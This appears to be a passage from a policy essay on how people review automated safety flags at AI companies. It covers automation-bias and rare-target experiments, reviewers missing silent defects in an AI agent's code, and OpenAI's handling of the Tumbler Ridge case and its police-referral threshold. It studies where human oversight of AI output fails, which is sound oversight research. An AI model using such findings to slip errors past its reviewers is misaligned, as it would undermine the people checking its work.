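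Outsourcing does not necessarily make reviewers independent. They no longer report to the unit that built the detector or pays for escalations, but their employer depends on the client for its next contract. If the client rewards low costs and few disputes, the subcontractor's managers have good reason to pass that pressure on to reviewers. Reviewers may also have no direct way to tell the client's engineers that a classifier keeps making the same mistake.

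Disturbing material can harm reviewers as well as their work. One Robodebt employee told the royal commission that they had heard several suicide attempts over the phone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. People who review chatbot flags also read about suicide and violence, but they usually don't see the messages live or have to reply. That may be less distressing than a phone call, but a reviewer who learns that someone has died may still feel responsible.

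A distressed reviewer might be more likely to miss a real threat, either by skimming the worst passages or by starting to treat them as routine. This is plausible, but the royal commission's evidence covers harm to staff, not the accuracy of their decisions. A company could test the effect by giving the same seeded cases to reviewers with different amounts of recent exposure to distressing material, provided the cases did not add to the harm.

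The royal commission recommended more social workers to support both staff and benefit recipients. Members of a safety team would also need to be able to use such support without being penalized. A contractor who expects to lose shifts after asking for a break from violent material will probably keep quiet, and so will a reviewer who expects the same for challenging a flag. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects only those reviewers who oversee the automated systems that manage platform workers.

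## Controlled experiments on people checking machine output

In a real workplace, quotas, managers and the fear of blame all affect reviewers at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, and they know the right answers because they choose the cases. The experiments in this section come mostly from medicine, hiring, programming and visual search, and none tested professional safety reviewers.

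### Wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
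|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got most cases wrong. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying these figures directly to medical practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI's 30% error rate would be high for a medical product, but it is close to what some safety reviewers face. At fal, for example, reviewers rejected 28% of the image classifier's high-confidence flags.

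In a later experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten mammogram readers judged cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely.

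The tool's false alarms did not have the same effect. In cases where it wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers correctly cleared more patients with the tool than without it (39% against 21%). Missing warnings therefore seem to have misled readers more than false ones did, but this was a small pilot study, and everyone read unaided first, so practice may have affected the results.

A detector that highlights passages could cause the same problem. Suppose it highlights an insult in message 12 of a conversation but nothing in message 40, where the user describes the supervisor's route home. A reviewer who trusts the highlighting may judge the insult correctly and skim past the threat.

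People sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader saw a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms. This is another reason for safety teams to make second reviews blind.

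### Explanations and unfair advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, descriptions of invented patients with depression. The clinicians chose an antidepressant, sometimes after seeing a recommendation and an explanation for it. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0).

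| Situation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with no recommendation | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with a correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Clinicians with an incorrect recommendation | 0.299 |
| Clinicians with an incorrect recommendation and a list of patient features behind it | 0.262 |
| The simulated system's recommendations alone | 0.667 |

Incorrect recommendations lowered the clinicians' scores, while correct ones made no statistically reliable difference. Across all recommendations, the clinicians did no better than without help, and much worse than they would have done by accepting every recommendation.

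The experiment is better evidence that explanations fail to protect people from bad advice than that they make its effects worse. The lowest score, sometimes taken as proof that simple explanations mislead people, was significantly below the clinicians' unaided score. But clinicians given incorrect recommendations with no explanation scored 0.298, and the margin of error for that figure overlaps widely with the one for the lowest score.

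For safety reviewers, a similar explanation might read "job loss, former supervisor, night shift." All three details would be accurate whether the messages came from a man planning an attack on the warehouse or a man writing a crime novel about such an attack. The reviewer would learn what the classifier had reacted to, but not which man had written the messages.

The clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, but greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower accuracy. A course on how AI fails could therefore teach reviewers to distrust a detector without teaching them to recognize when it is wrong.

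In the largest experiment, on discrimination, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done on an arithmetic task or how much that applicant had repaid in an investment game.

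About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned the generic AI group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

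The professionals did not follow either AI very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion" (a reluctance to use a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

The grades still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women over men. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The biased advice had shifted their decisions as a group, though an auditor who saw overrides in nearly half of the cases might have concluded that they were judging independently.

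The often-repeated finding that the professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness came from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, not from the experiment. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. This is weak evidence that reviewers respond to their employer's incentives, because the researchers recorded what people said about their work, not what they did under pressure.

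The volunteers also wanted to know when to override the AI and whether their past decisions had turned out well. In their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recommend written guidance on overrides, a way for people to justify them, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and biases.

### Rare targets and limited time

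Dangerous conversations are rare in a queue where only 8% of flags are correct, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Later research suggests this happens because people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and want more evidence before they report one.

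Signal detection theory can distinguish this greater caution from a loss of ability. It starts with the share of real targets a person reports (H) and the share of harmless items they wrongly report (F).

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Here d′ measures how well someone tells targets from harmless items, and c measures how much evidence they require before reporting a target. When targets become rare, d′ typically stays about the same while c rises.

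Reviewers who uphold 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones have a d′ of 2.9 and a c of 0.2. If a long run of false flags raises c to 0.9 and leaves d′ unchanged, they will uphold 71% of true flags and 0.9% of false ones. In the background example's queue of 10,900 flags, their total mistakes would fall from about 590 to about 350, which would look like an improvement to a manager who counted every mistake equally. But they would dismiss about 260 dangerous conversations instead of 90.

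*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Safety reviewers with the same miss rate would dismiss about 460 of the 900 dangerous conversations in the queue. The experiment does not establish the miss rate for trained people reading text, but its target rate was close to the one in the example.

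Mind wandering may explain much of the effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the groups.

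Participants whose minds had wandered also took longer on displays without a target, so a long review time doesn't prove that a reviewer was concentrating.

Giving people more time does not necessarily reduce misses. Kunar and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which slowing participants down had little effect. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people competed on a medical app to label blood cells, with no time limit. When 20% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of these, with or without feedback.

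But a person can take in a picture of a cell almost at once, while the sixty messages in the warehouse conversation take about 12 minutes to read. These experiments suggest that extra time will not make an inattentive reviewer more attentive once they have seen the evidence, but a reviewer still needs enough time to read it.

Attempts to reduce misses have had mixed success. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried improved detection. That method used short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Kunar and colleagues read the same research more favourably, counting double reading as another method that worked. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over double reading.

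Motivation makes some difference. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when these earned a higher reward than common ones. Kunar and colleagues had people without medical training look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. Those who were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the usual rate, went on to miss fewer. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without (d′) did not change, so they had only become more willing to report a cancer.

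Hearing about the medical importance of the task helped participants find cancers, but signing a pledge to do their best did not. A safety team could try showing reviewers why their work matters by telling them what happened after earlier flags, including those that colleagues wrongly dismissed.

### Checking an AI agent's work

Experiments with recent AI systems show some of the same weaknesses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a "silent defect" that passed them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

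Participants readily noticed the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment were also about as confident after bad advice as after good advice. A company therefore learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

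Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time would have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that longer checking led to better results.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the visible failure made no difference when all task orders were combined. If the pattern is real, the effect of an occasional warning to safety reviewers will wear off quickly.

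Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For safety flags, this favors hiring people who understand threats and self-harm over people who are only used to working with a detector.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users beforehand. Under time pressure, these users cared more about finishing than about understanding how the AI had reached its result, and some only realised later that they had not checked it. Their accounts fit the results of Anthropic's test, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands. But neither study randomly gave people more or less time, so it is unclear how much time pressure contributed.

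### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If a machine's answer influences people, one remedy is to have them decide before they see it. This is a kind of "cognitive forcing", a term Dissanayake and colleagues use for methods that make people think about a problem before or while they receive AI help. In safety review, the software would hide the detector's score until the reviewer had recorded a verdict.

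In the mammogram experiment with the commercial tool, unaided readers found about 10 of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, but only five or six when they could see its output. If readers had recorded their own judgement before seeing the output, and the clinic had followed up every case that either the reader or the AI found suspicious, the clinic would still have followed up about 10 of those cancers. It would also have followed up many more healthy patients.

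Some breast screening programmes have tried a version of this, using the AI as an independent reader and adding a further review when it disagrees with the radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial described in the double-reading study, an AI replaced one of two radiologists. The programme found about as many cancers with half as many independent human readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. A safety team would likewise need experienced people to settle disagreements between independent judgements.

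Safety reviewers cannot be fully independent of the detector, because they see only conversations it has flagged, and they know this even when the score and label are hidden. Mixing in unflagged cases, as the Dutch regulator suggested, would reduce the detector's influence on their judgment.

Without highlighted passages, a reviewer with 12 minutes can still read the warehouse conversation from the beginning, but one with 40 seconds may never find the flagged sentence. The company could always hide the score, but hide the highlights only when the reviewer has time to read everything. Reviewers might also stick to a mistaken first verdict, so they should be able to change it.

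### When a person and a machine beat the better of the two

The EDPS lists the belief that people and machines automatically work better together among its flawed assumptions about oversight. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested that belief with 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g:

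g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the combination's average performance, M₂ is the comparison group's, and s is the typical spread of individual results. J corrects for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the combination did better than the comparison group by half a standard deviation.

People working with AI did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

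| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | 0.19, not reliably different from zero |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know better when to trust the AI.

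Safety reviewers can still be useful, even though spotting fake reviews is the closer of the two tasks to content moderation. A company that acted on every flag in the background example would be right 8% of the time, and an attentive reviewer can easily beat that. The balance between reviewer and detector may be different when the detector is a reasoning model that has read the whole conversation. A company should therefore measure its reviewers and its detector separately for each kind of flag before deciding how to combine them.

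The 2024 analysis covers experiments published up to June 2023, most of them on older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect newer experiments on generative AI from 420 papers. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters measured the AI by itself.

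In the newer experiments, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. For safety flags, software could collect the relevant messages and account history while the reviewer judges what the user meant. Explanations were also associated with larger improvements over people working alone, though they made no reliable difference in the 2024 analysis. Both findings are exploratory because the experiments also differed in many other ways.

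These averages measure task performance. They leave out other reasons to involve a person, such as a legal right to human intervention or the need for someone to be accountable for a police referral.

### How far the experiments carry over

The table matches the main experiments with the safety work they most resemble.

| Experiment | Participants | Most similar safety work | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
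| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | A queue where about 70% of flags are correct | Simulated AI and old images |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | Flags that come with short reasons | Invented patients |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals | Cases with a score for each user | Applicants known only by a few characteristics |
| Epping and colleagues, field experiment | 290 app users | A queue where 20% of flags are correct | Images instead of conversations |
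| Dewis and colleagues | 60 online participants | A long run of false flags | A dull task with no consequences |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | Checking an agent's finished work | Errors that testing can confirm |

Most of these tasks were short, and nobody suffered if a participant was wrong. Real reviewers may do better because they care about the people involved. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the loss of vigilance often seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read real mammograms. But real reviewers also do the work for months, which gives bad habits more time to form.

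No employer was watching the participants either. A radiologist who accepted a wrong suggestion in the experiment was not avoiding paperwork or a reprimand, so the result is good evidence that people defer to machines even without such pressure. The experiment did not measure how much more they would defer under a manager like those in the Polish job centres. The professionals who often ignored the AI's grades might also have followed them more closely if they had needed to justify every override in writing.

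### Green's argument and the replies

The policy scholar Ben Green uses evidence of this kind to argue against laws that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. In his view, people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, such as noticing an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. He concludes that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because officials and vendors can point to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes. Having that person in place also makes it easier for officials and vendors to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

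Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that there is evidence the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the hiring and lending experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, which is close to Green's first step.

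The experiments support a more limited version of that step. People often miss a machine's errors, but in the 2024 meta-analysis they improved on the AI when they were already better than it at the task. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County also overrode faulty scores more often than sound ones. Whether people can oversee a system depends on the task and their working conditions, so a general rule that "a human must review the decision" does not guarantee effective oversight, though a general rule against relying on reviewers would remove some protection.

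Green's second step can hold even when reviewers are fairly good, because a company could still use them as an excuse not to fix a poor detector.

Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong motives, and proposes designing oversight around that possibility, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". Among other safeguards, overseers would rotate, decide collectively and take tests whose results are published.

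Rotating reviewers could break up the monotony that seems to cause many misses, and it would stop one person's habits from shaping a queue for years. But experience partly protected the radiologists, and skill helped the programmers. A company could get most of the benefit of rotation by moving reviewers between kinds of flags during the week, while keeping people who have learned to recognise a veiled threat.

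Collective decisions work only if individual reviewers are usually right. If each of three reviewers independently recognises a real threat with probability p, the chance that a majority does so is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is higher than p when p is above 50% and lower when p is below 50%. In the blood cell experiment with 10% cancerous cells, the average student missed slightly more than half of the cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven students missed more than a single student did. The next table shows how much the voting rule matters.

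| Chance that one reviewer recognises a threat | Majority of three | Majority of seven | Any one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 78% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 94% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

The last column looks best, but if each reviewer wrongly upholds 5% of false flags, the three together will wrongly uphold about 14%. As with two reviewers, shared mistakes would make all these effects smaller in practice.

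Published tests would let outsiders check a company's claims about its reviewers, if the right answers are known. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that this is difficult when the correct outcome is itself disputed, as with fairness in hiring. It considers expert testimony the only workable way, for now, to prove that automation bias affected a decision. For safety flags, a company could publish results for cases where later events showed the right answer, and report separately how often specialists disagree about the rest. It should publish only totals, because the cases themselves could teach people to word threats so that reviewers miss them.

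Another reply to Green is that better procedures can make reviewers more accurate. In their field experiment, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20%. When they raised the share in the images that came with feedback from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. A safety team could similarly give reviewers feedback on a balanced set of true and false flags, even if most flags in their queue are false.

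Epping and colleagues also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then corrected the answers with a formula.

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original probability and f the corrected one. The researchers chose α and β so that the corrected probabilities fit the images with known answers. If people consistently underestimate the danger, β will be positive. With α = 1 and β = 1.5, for example, an estimate of 35% becomes 71%, while one of 5% becomes only 19%.

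The correction worked well for groups but not for individuals. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, correcting each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate to around 60%. When the researchers also corrected the average of nine people's answers, the group missed only about 9% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of noncancerous ones. A simple majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells.

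Assigning nine reviewers to every flag would be far too expensive, but a company could use this method for a few serious cases in which a single reviewer is unsure. It would first need enough similar cases with known outcomes to calculate the correction, and would have to recalculate whenever the detector or the mix of flags changed. To meet Green's standard, the company would also have to compare the method with ordinary review on settled cases before using it to decide what happens to a user.

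## Who may escalate a flag at an AI company

In most of the experiments, the person who checked the machine's output also made the decision. At an AI company, the person who reads a threatening conversation may only be able to recommend telling the police, while someone more senior decides. If that person decides against it, the review protects no one, even if it was careful and correct.

Eight months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI reviewed the attacker's ChatGPT account and banned it without telling the police. One question in the lawsuits that followed is whether the company's investigators had asked to refer the case to the police.

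### The Tumbler Ridge case

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this outline in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that it then went to human review. Reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

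The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and finally herself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the community for not alerting the police.

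Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises press reports that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that OpenAI staff debated alerting the police before deciding against it. The debate suggests that someone took a referral to the police seriously, but it doesn't show how many people wanted one.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). According to one of the April suits, the original flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which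 handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. One September complaint alleges that Chris Lehane, the head of that team, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman approved it.

That last allegation is made "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but do not know firsthand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. He also denied that political or public relations factors played a part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral or who made the final decision. The plaintiffs could therefore be right that someone overruled the investigators, even if they are wrong about Lehane. But what OpenAI has confirmed is also consistent with the investigators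 debating the case and deciding for themselves that it fell below the threshold.

### What counts as imminent and credible

OpenAI's test in June 2025 was whether a threat was both credible and imminent. A threat is credible if the user seems to mean it and be able to carry it out, and imminent if the attack seems close. If the man who lost his warehouse job and asked when the night shift ends was using the crime novel as a cover story, his threat might be credible but not imminent.

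The imminence requirement has a purpose because police can act on an attack planned for tonight, while predictions over many months are unreliable. But it excludes people who move towards violence slowly. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who asked only whether an attack was imminent might have correctly answered no.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company had started this work several months before her letter of 26 February, so the revision was probably under way before the shooting. The revision seems to have changed the evidence OpenAI looks for more than the standard itself, which OpenAI was still describing in April 2026 as an "imminent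 and credible risk of harm to others".

An invented example shows the harm such a change can do. Suppose investigators examine 1,080 escalated cases in three months, and 80 of the users will attack someone unless they are stopped. Each of those 80 has a 50% chance of having mentioned a target, a 50% chance of having mentioned means, and a 50% chance of having mentioned timing. For the other 1,000 users, each chance is 20%, because novelists and angry people mention such things too.

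| Rule for a referral | Dangerous users referred | Other users referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing all mentioned | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| At least two of the three | 40 | 104 | 28% |
| At least one of the three | 70 | 488 | 13% |

The strict rule misses 70 of the 80 dangerous users, and the loosest leads to police referrals for 488 people who would not have hurt anyone. Real attackers are probably much rarer. If there were eight dangerous users instead of 80, only about 1.4% of referrals under the loosest rule would be correct. An experienced investigator should do better than any of these rules by asking how the details fit together, which is a good reason to involve specialists.

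O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. If so, the outcome resulted from the threshold rather than a careless reading, at least by the company's telling. But OpenAI made this judgement after it knew about eight deaths, and people find warning signs more obvious when they know what happened next. OpenAI could test this more fairly by giving the June 2025 material, with the identifying details changed, to investigators who did not recognise it, mixed in with similar cases that led to no harm. It would then learn whether they would refer this account and how many harmless users they would refer too.

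### Final say, dissent and the way past a refusal

Kwon says that the investigations team and the legal department both report to him. That contradicts the plaintiffs on an important point, but it also means that the investigators answer to an executive with wider responsibilities for the company. An investigator whose recommendation is rejected at that level has few people left to ask. This is not evidence that he or anyone else put business first, since everyone at a company eventually reports to somebody who has to think about business.

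No public record shows who argued for what in June 2025. A short written record would have settled much of the present dispute. It would have included the investigators' recommendation, dated before the decision, as well as the decision-maker's name, the test in force and the reasons for any refusal. It would have protected any investigators who had asked for a referral and, if Kwon is right, Lehane as well.

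OpenAI describes how users can appeal a ban, but it describes no procedure for employees who object to a decision not to refer a case. The people in danger cannot appeal either, since they do not know that the case exists. Under the EDPS checklist, disagreements between reviewers would go to senior management. If the plaintiffs are right, that would not have helped here, because senior management did not follow the recommendation.

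A ban also makes a refusal harder to correct, because it ends the conversations that might have changed someone's mind. The company can easily regard the case as closed when it has only lost sight of the user. One remedy would be to schedule a review of each refusal in a serious case for a few weeks later, including a search for new accounts by the same person.

Such a search might have found what OpenAI described in its latest court filing. According to Bot Mutiny, the company counted over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT in Van Rootselaar's conversations and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. OpenAI also said that she complained about updates made in autumn 2025 and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

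These figures are evidence that the chatbot replied appropriately, but they don't justify the decision about the police. The 1,800 refusals are relevant to that decision only if many came before the ban, when reviewers could have seen them. The complaint about the updates presumably came from the second account, because OpenAI had closed the first in June. If so, ChatGPT was declining violent requests from someone the company had already banned for violence, and nobody there knew she was back. The fall in her use is also a reminder that a dangerous user can switch to a competitor, which won't know what the first company suspected.

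### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In the process OpenAI described in April 2026, flagged cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a second level of review, a more thorough investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria. The company has not published those criteria or explained whether the outside experts' advice can override a manager's.

OpenAI's wording on the final step, referral to the police, has become firmer. Its earlier post *Helping people when they need it most* described a small team of reviewers with authority to ban accounts. If they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may" refer it to the police. The reviewers judged the threat, but the post did not give them authority to make the referral. By April 2026 the company was saying that it notifies the police when its test for referral is met. This leaves less room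 to refuse a referral on other grounds, although someone still has to decide whether the test is met.

O'Leary made further commitments to the Canadian government, including direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated detectors. Without direct contacts, an investigator who finds a threat in a small town abroad may lose hours finding the right officer.

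OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to its 30 October post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. That is a little over two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI says governments sent it 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year. The periods and the kinds of case differ, but the company now seems to approach the police about danger far more often than the police approach it.

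The number of referrals doesn't show whether OpenAI refers the right cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's post gives no breakdown by place or outcome. It would also help to know how many referrals the investigators recommended. If they recommended 210, managers approve almost all of them, but if they recommended 2,000, managers refuse nine out of ten and someone should review the refusals.

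OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new one every six months. The reports are to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", and as Rijo observes, the company will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share. Outsiders would learn most about escalation from the number of recommendations, the number of refusals, the number of refusals later reversed, and the median time from flag to referral.

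Some of the new measures take effect before anyone reviews the case. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. A pause interrupts the user sooner than waiting for human review would. But it warns nobody else, and a user who is serious about an attack learns from it that the company is watching.

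OpenAI has also begun to contact people other than the police. Since July 2026 it has notified parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for breaking its rules on violence. In April it announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact to be told when the user may need support. A parent or friend knows the user and does not arrive armed, so contacting one can be justified on weaker evidence than calling the police. But it can still cause serious harm, for example if the parent is the intended victim or the reason for the user's distress.

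None of this helps if the case waits too long. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. If the queue is far larger than the staff can read, as in the earlier arithmetic, even an excellent right of escalation would cover only the cases someone had opened.

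### What other developers publish

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed, while OpenAI's October post gives the number of police referrals but not the number of banned accounts. Neither company's figures show how often managers refused a referral that a reviewer had recommended, so the two companies cannot be compared on the most important point in the Tumbler Ridge case.

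Google's and Meta's emergency policies, which long predate their chatbots, let the company decide whether to involve the authorities but do not identify which employee makes that decision. Google's policy on government requests for data has allowed it to give information to the authorities when it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent death or serious physical harm. Meta's rules on violence and incitement have provided for working with police when the company sees a genuine risk of physical harm. Both policies were developed for emails, posts and private messages, which usually have a human recipient who can report a threat. A chatbot conversation has no such recipient, so the company's staff may be the only people who read the threat.

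Meta also has a limited form of outside appeal through its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020 and can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts. The board rules only on what may stay online, so it does not review whether Meta should have called the police.

### The case for restraint

Each escalation lets more people read a user's private conversations, and a referral lets the police read them. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. The Pulitzer Center's article opens with a woman called Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI gave the "uniquely private nature" of chatbot conversations as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

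Users have reason to worry about who reads their messages even when no one suspects them of anything. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. That work is separate from safety review, but few users will distinguish the two. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may decide not to mention them, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can suggest help.

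A mistaken referral to the police can do serious harm, and a police visit, unlike a ban, cannot be reversed on appeal. The officers who arrive at the user's door know only what the company told them, and they may be expecting an armed person. The user may be writing fiction, asleep or in the middle of a mental health crisis.

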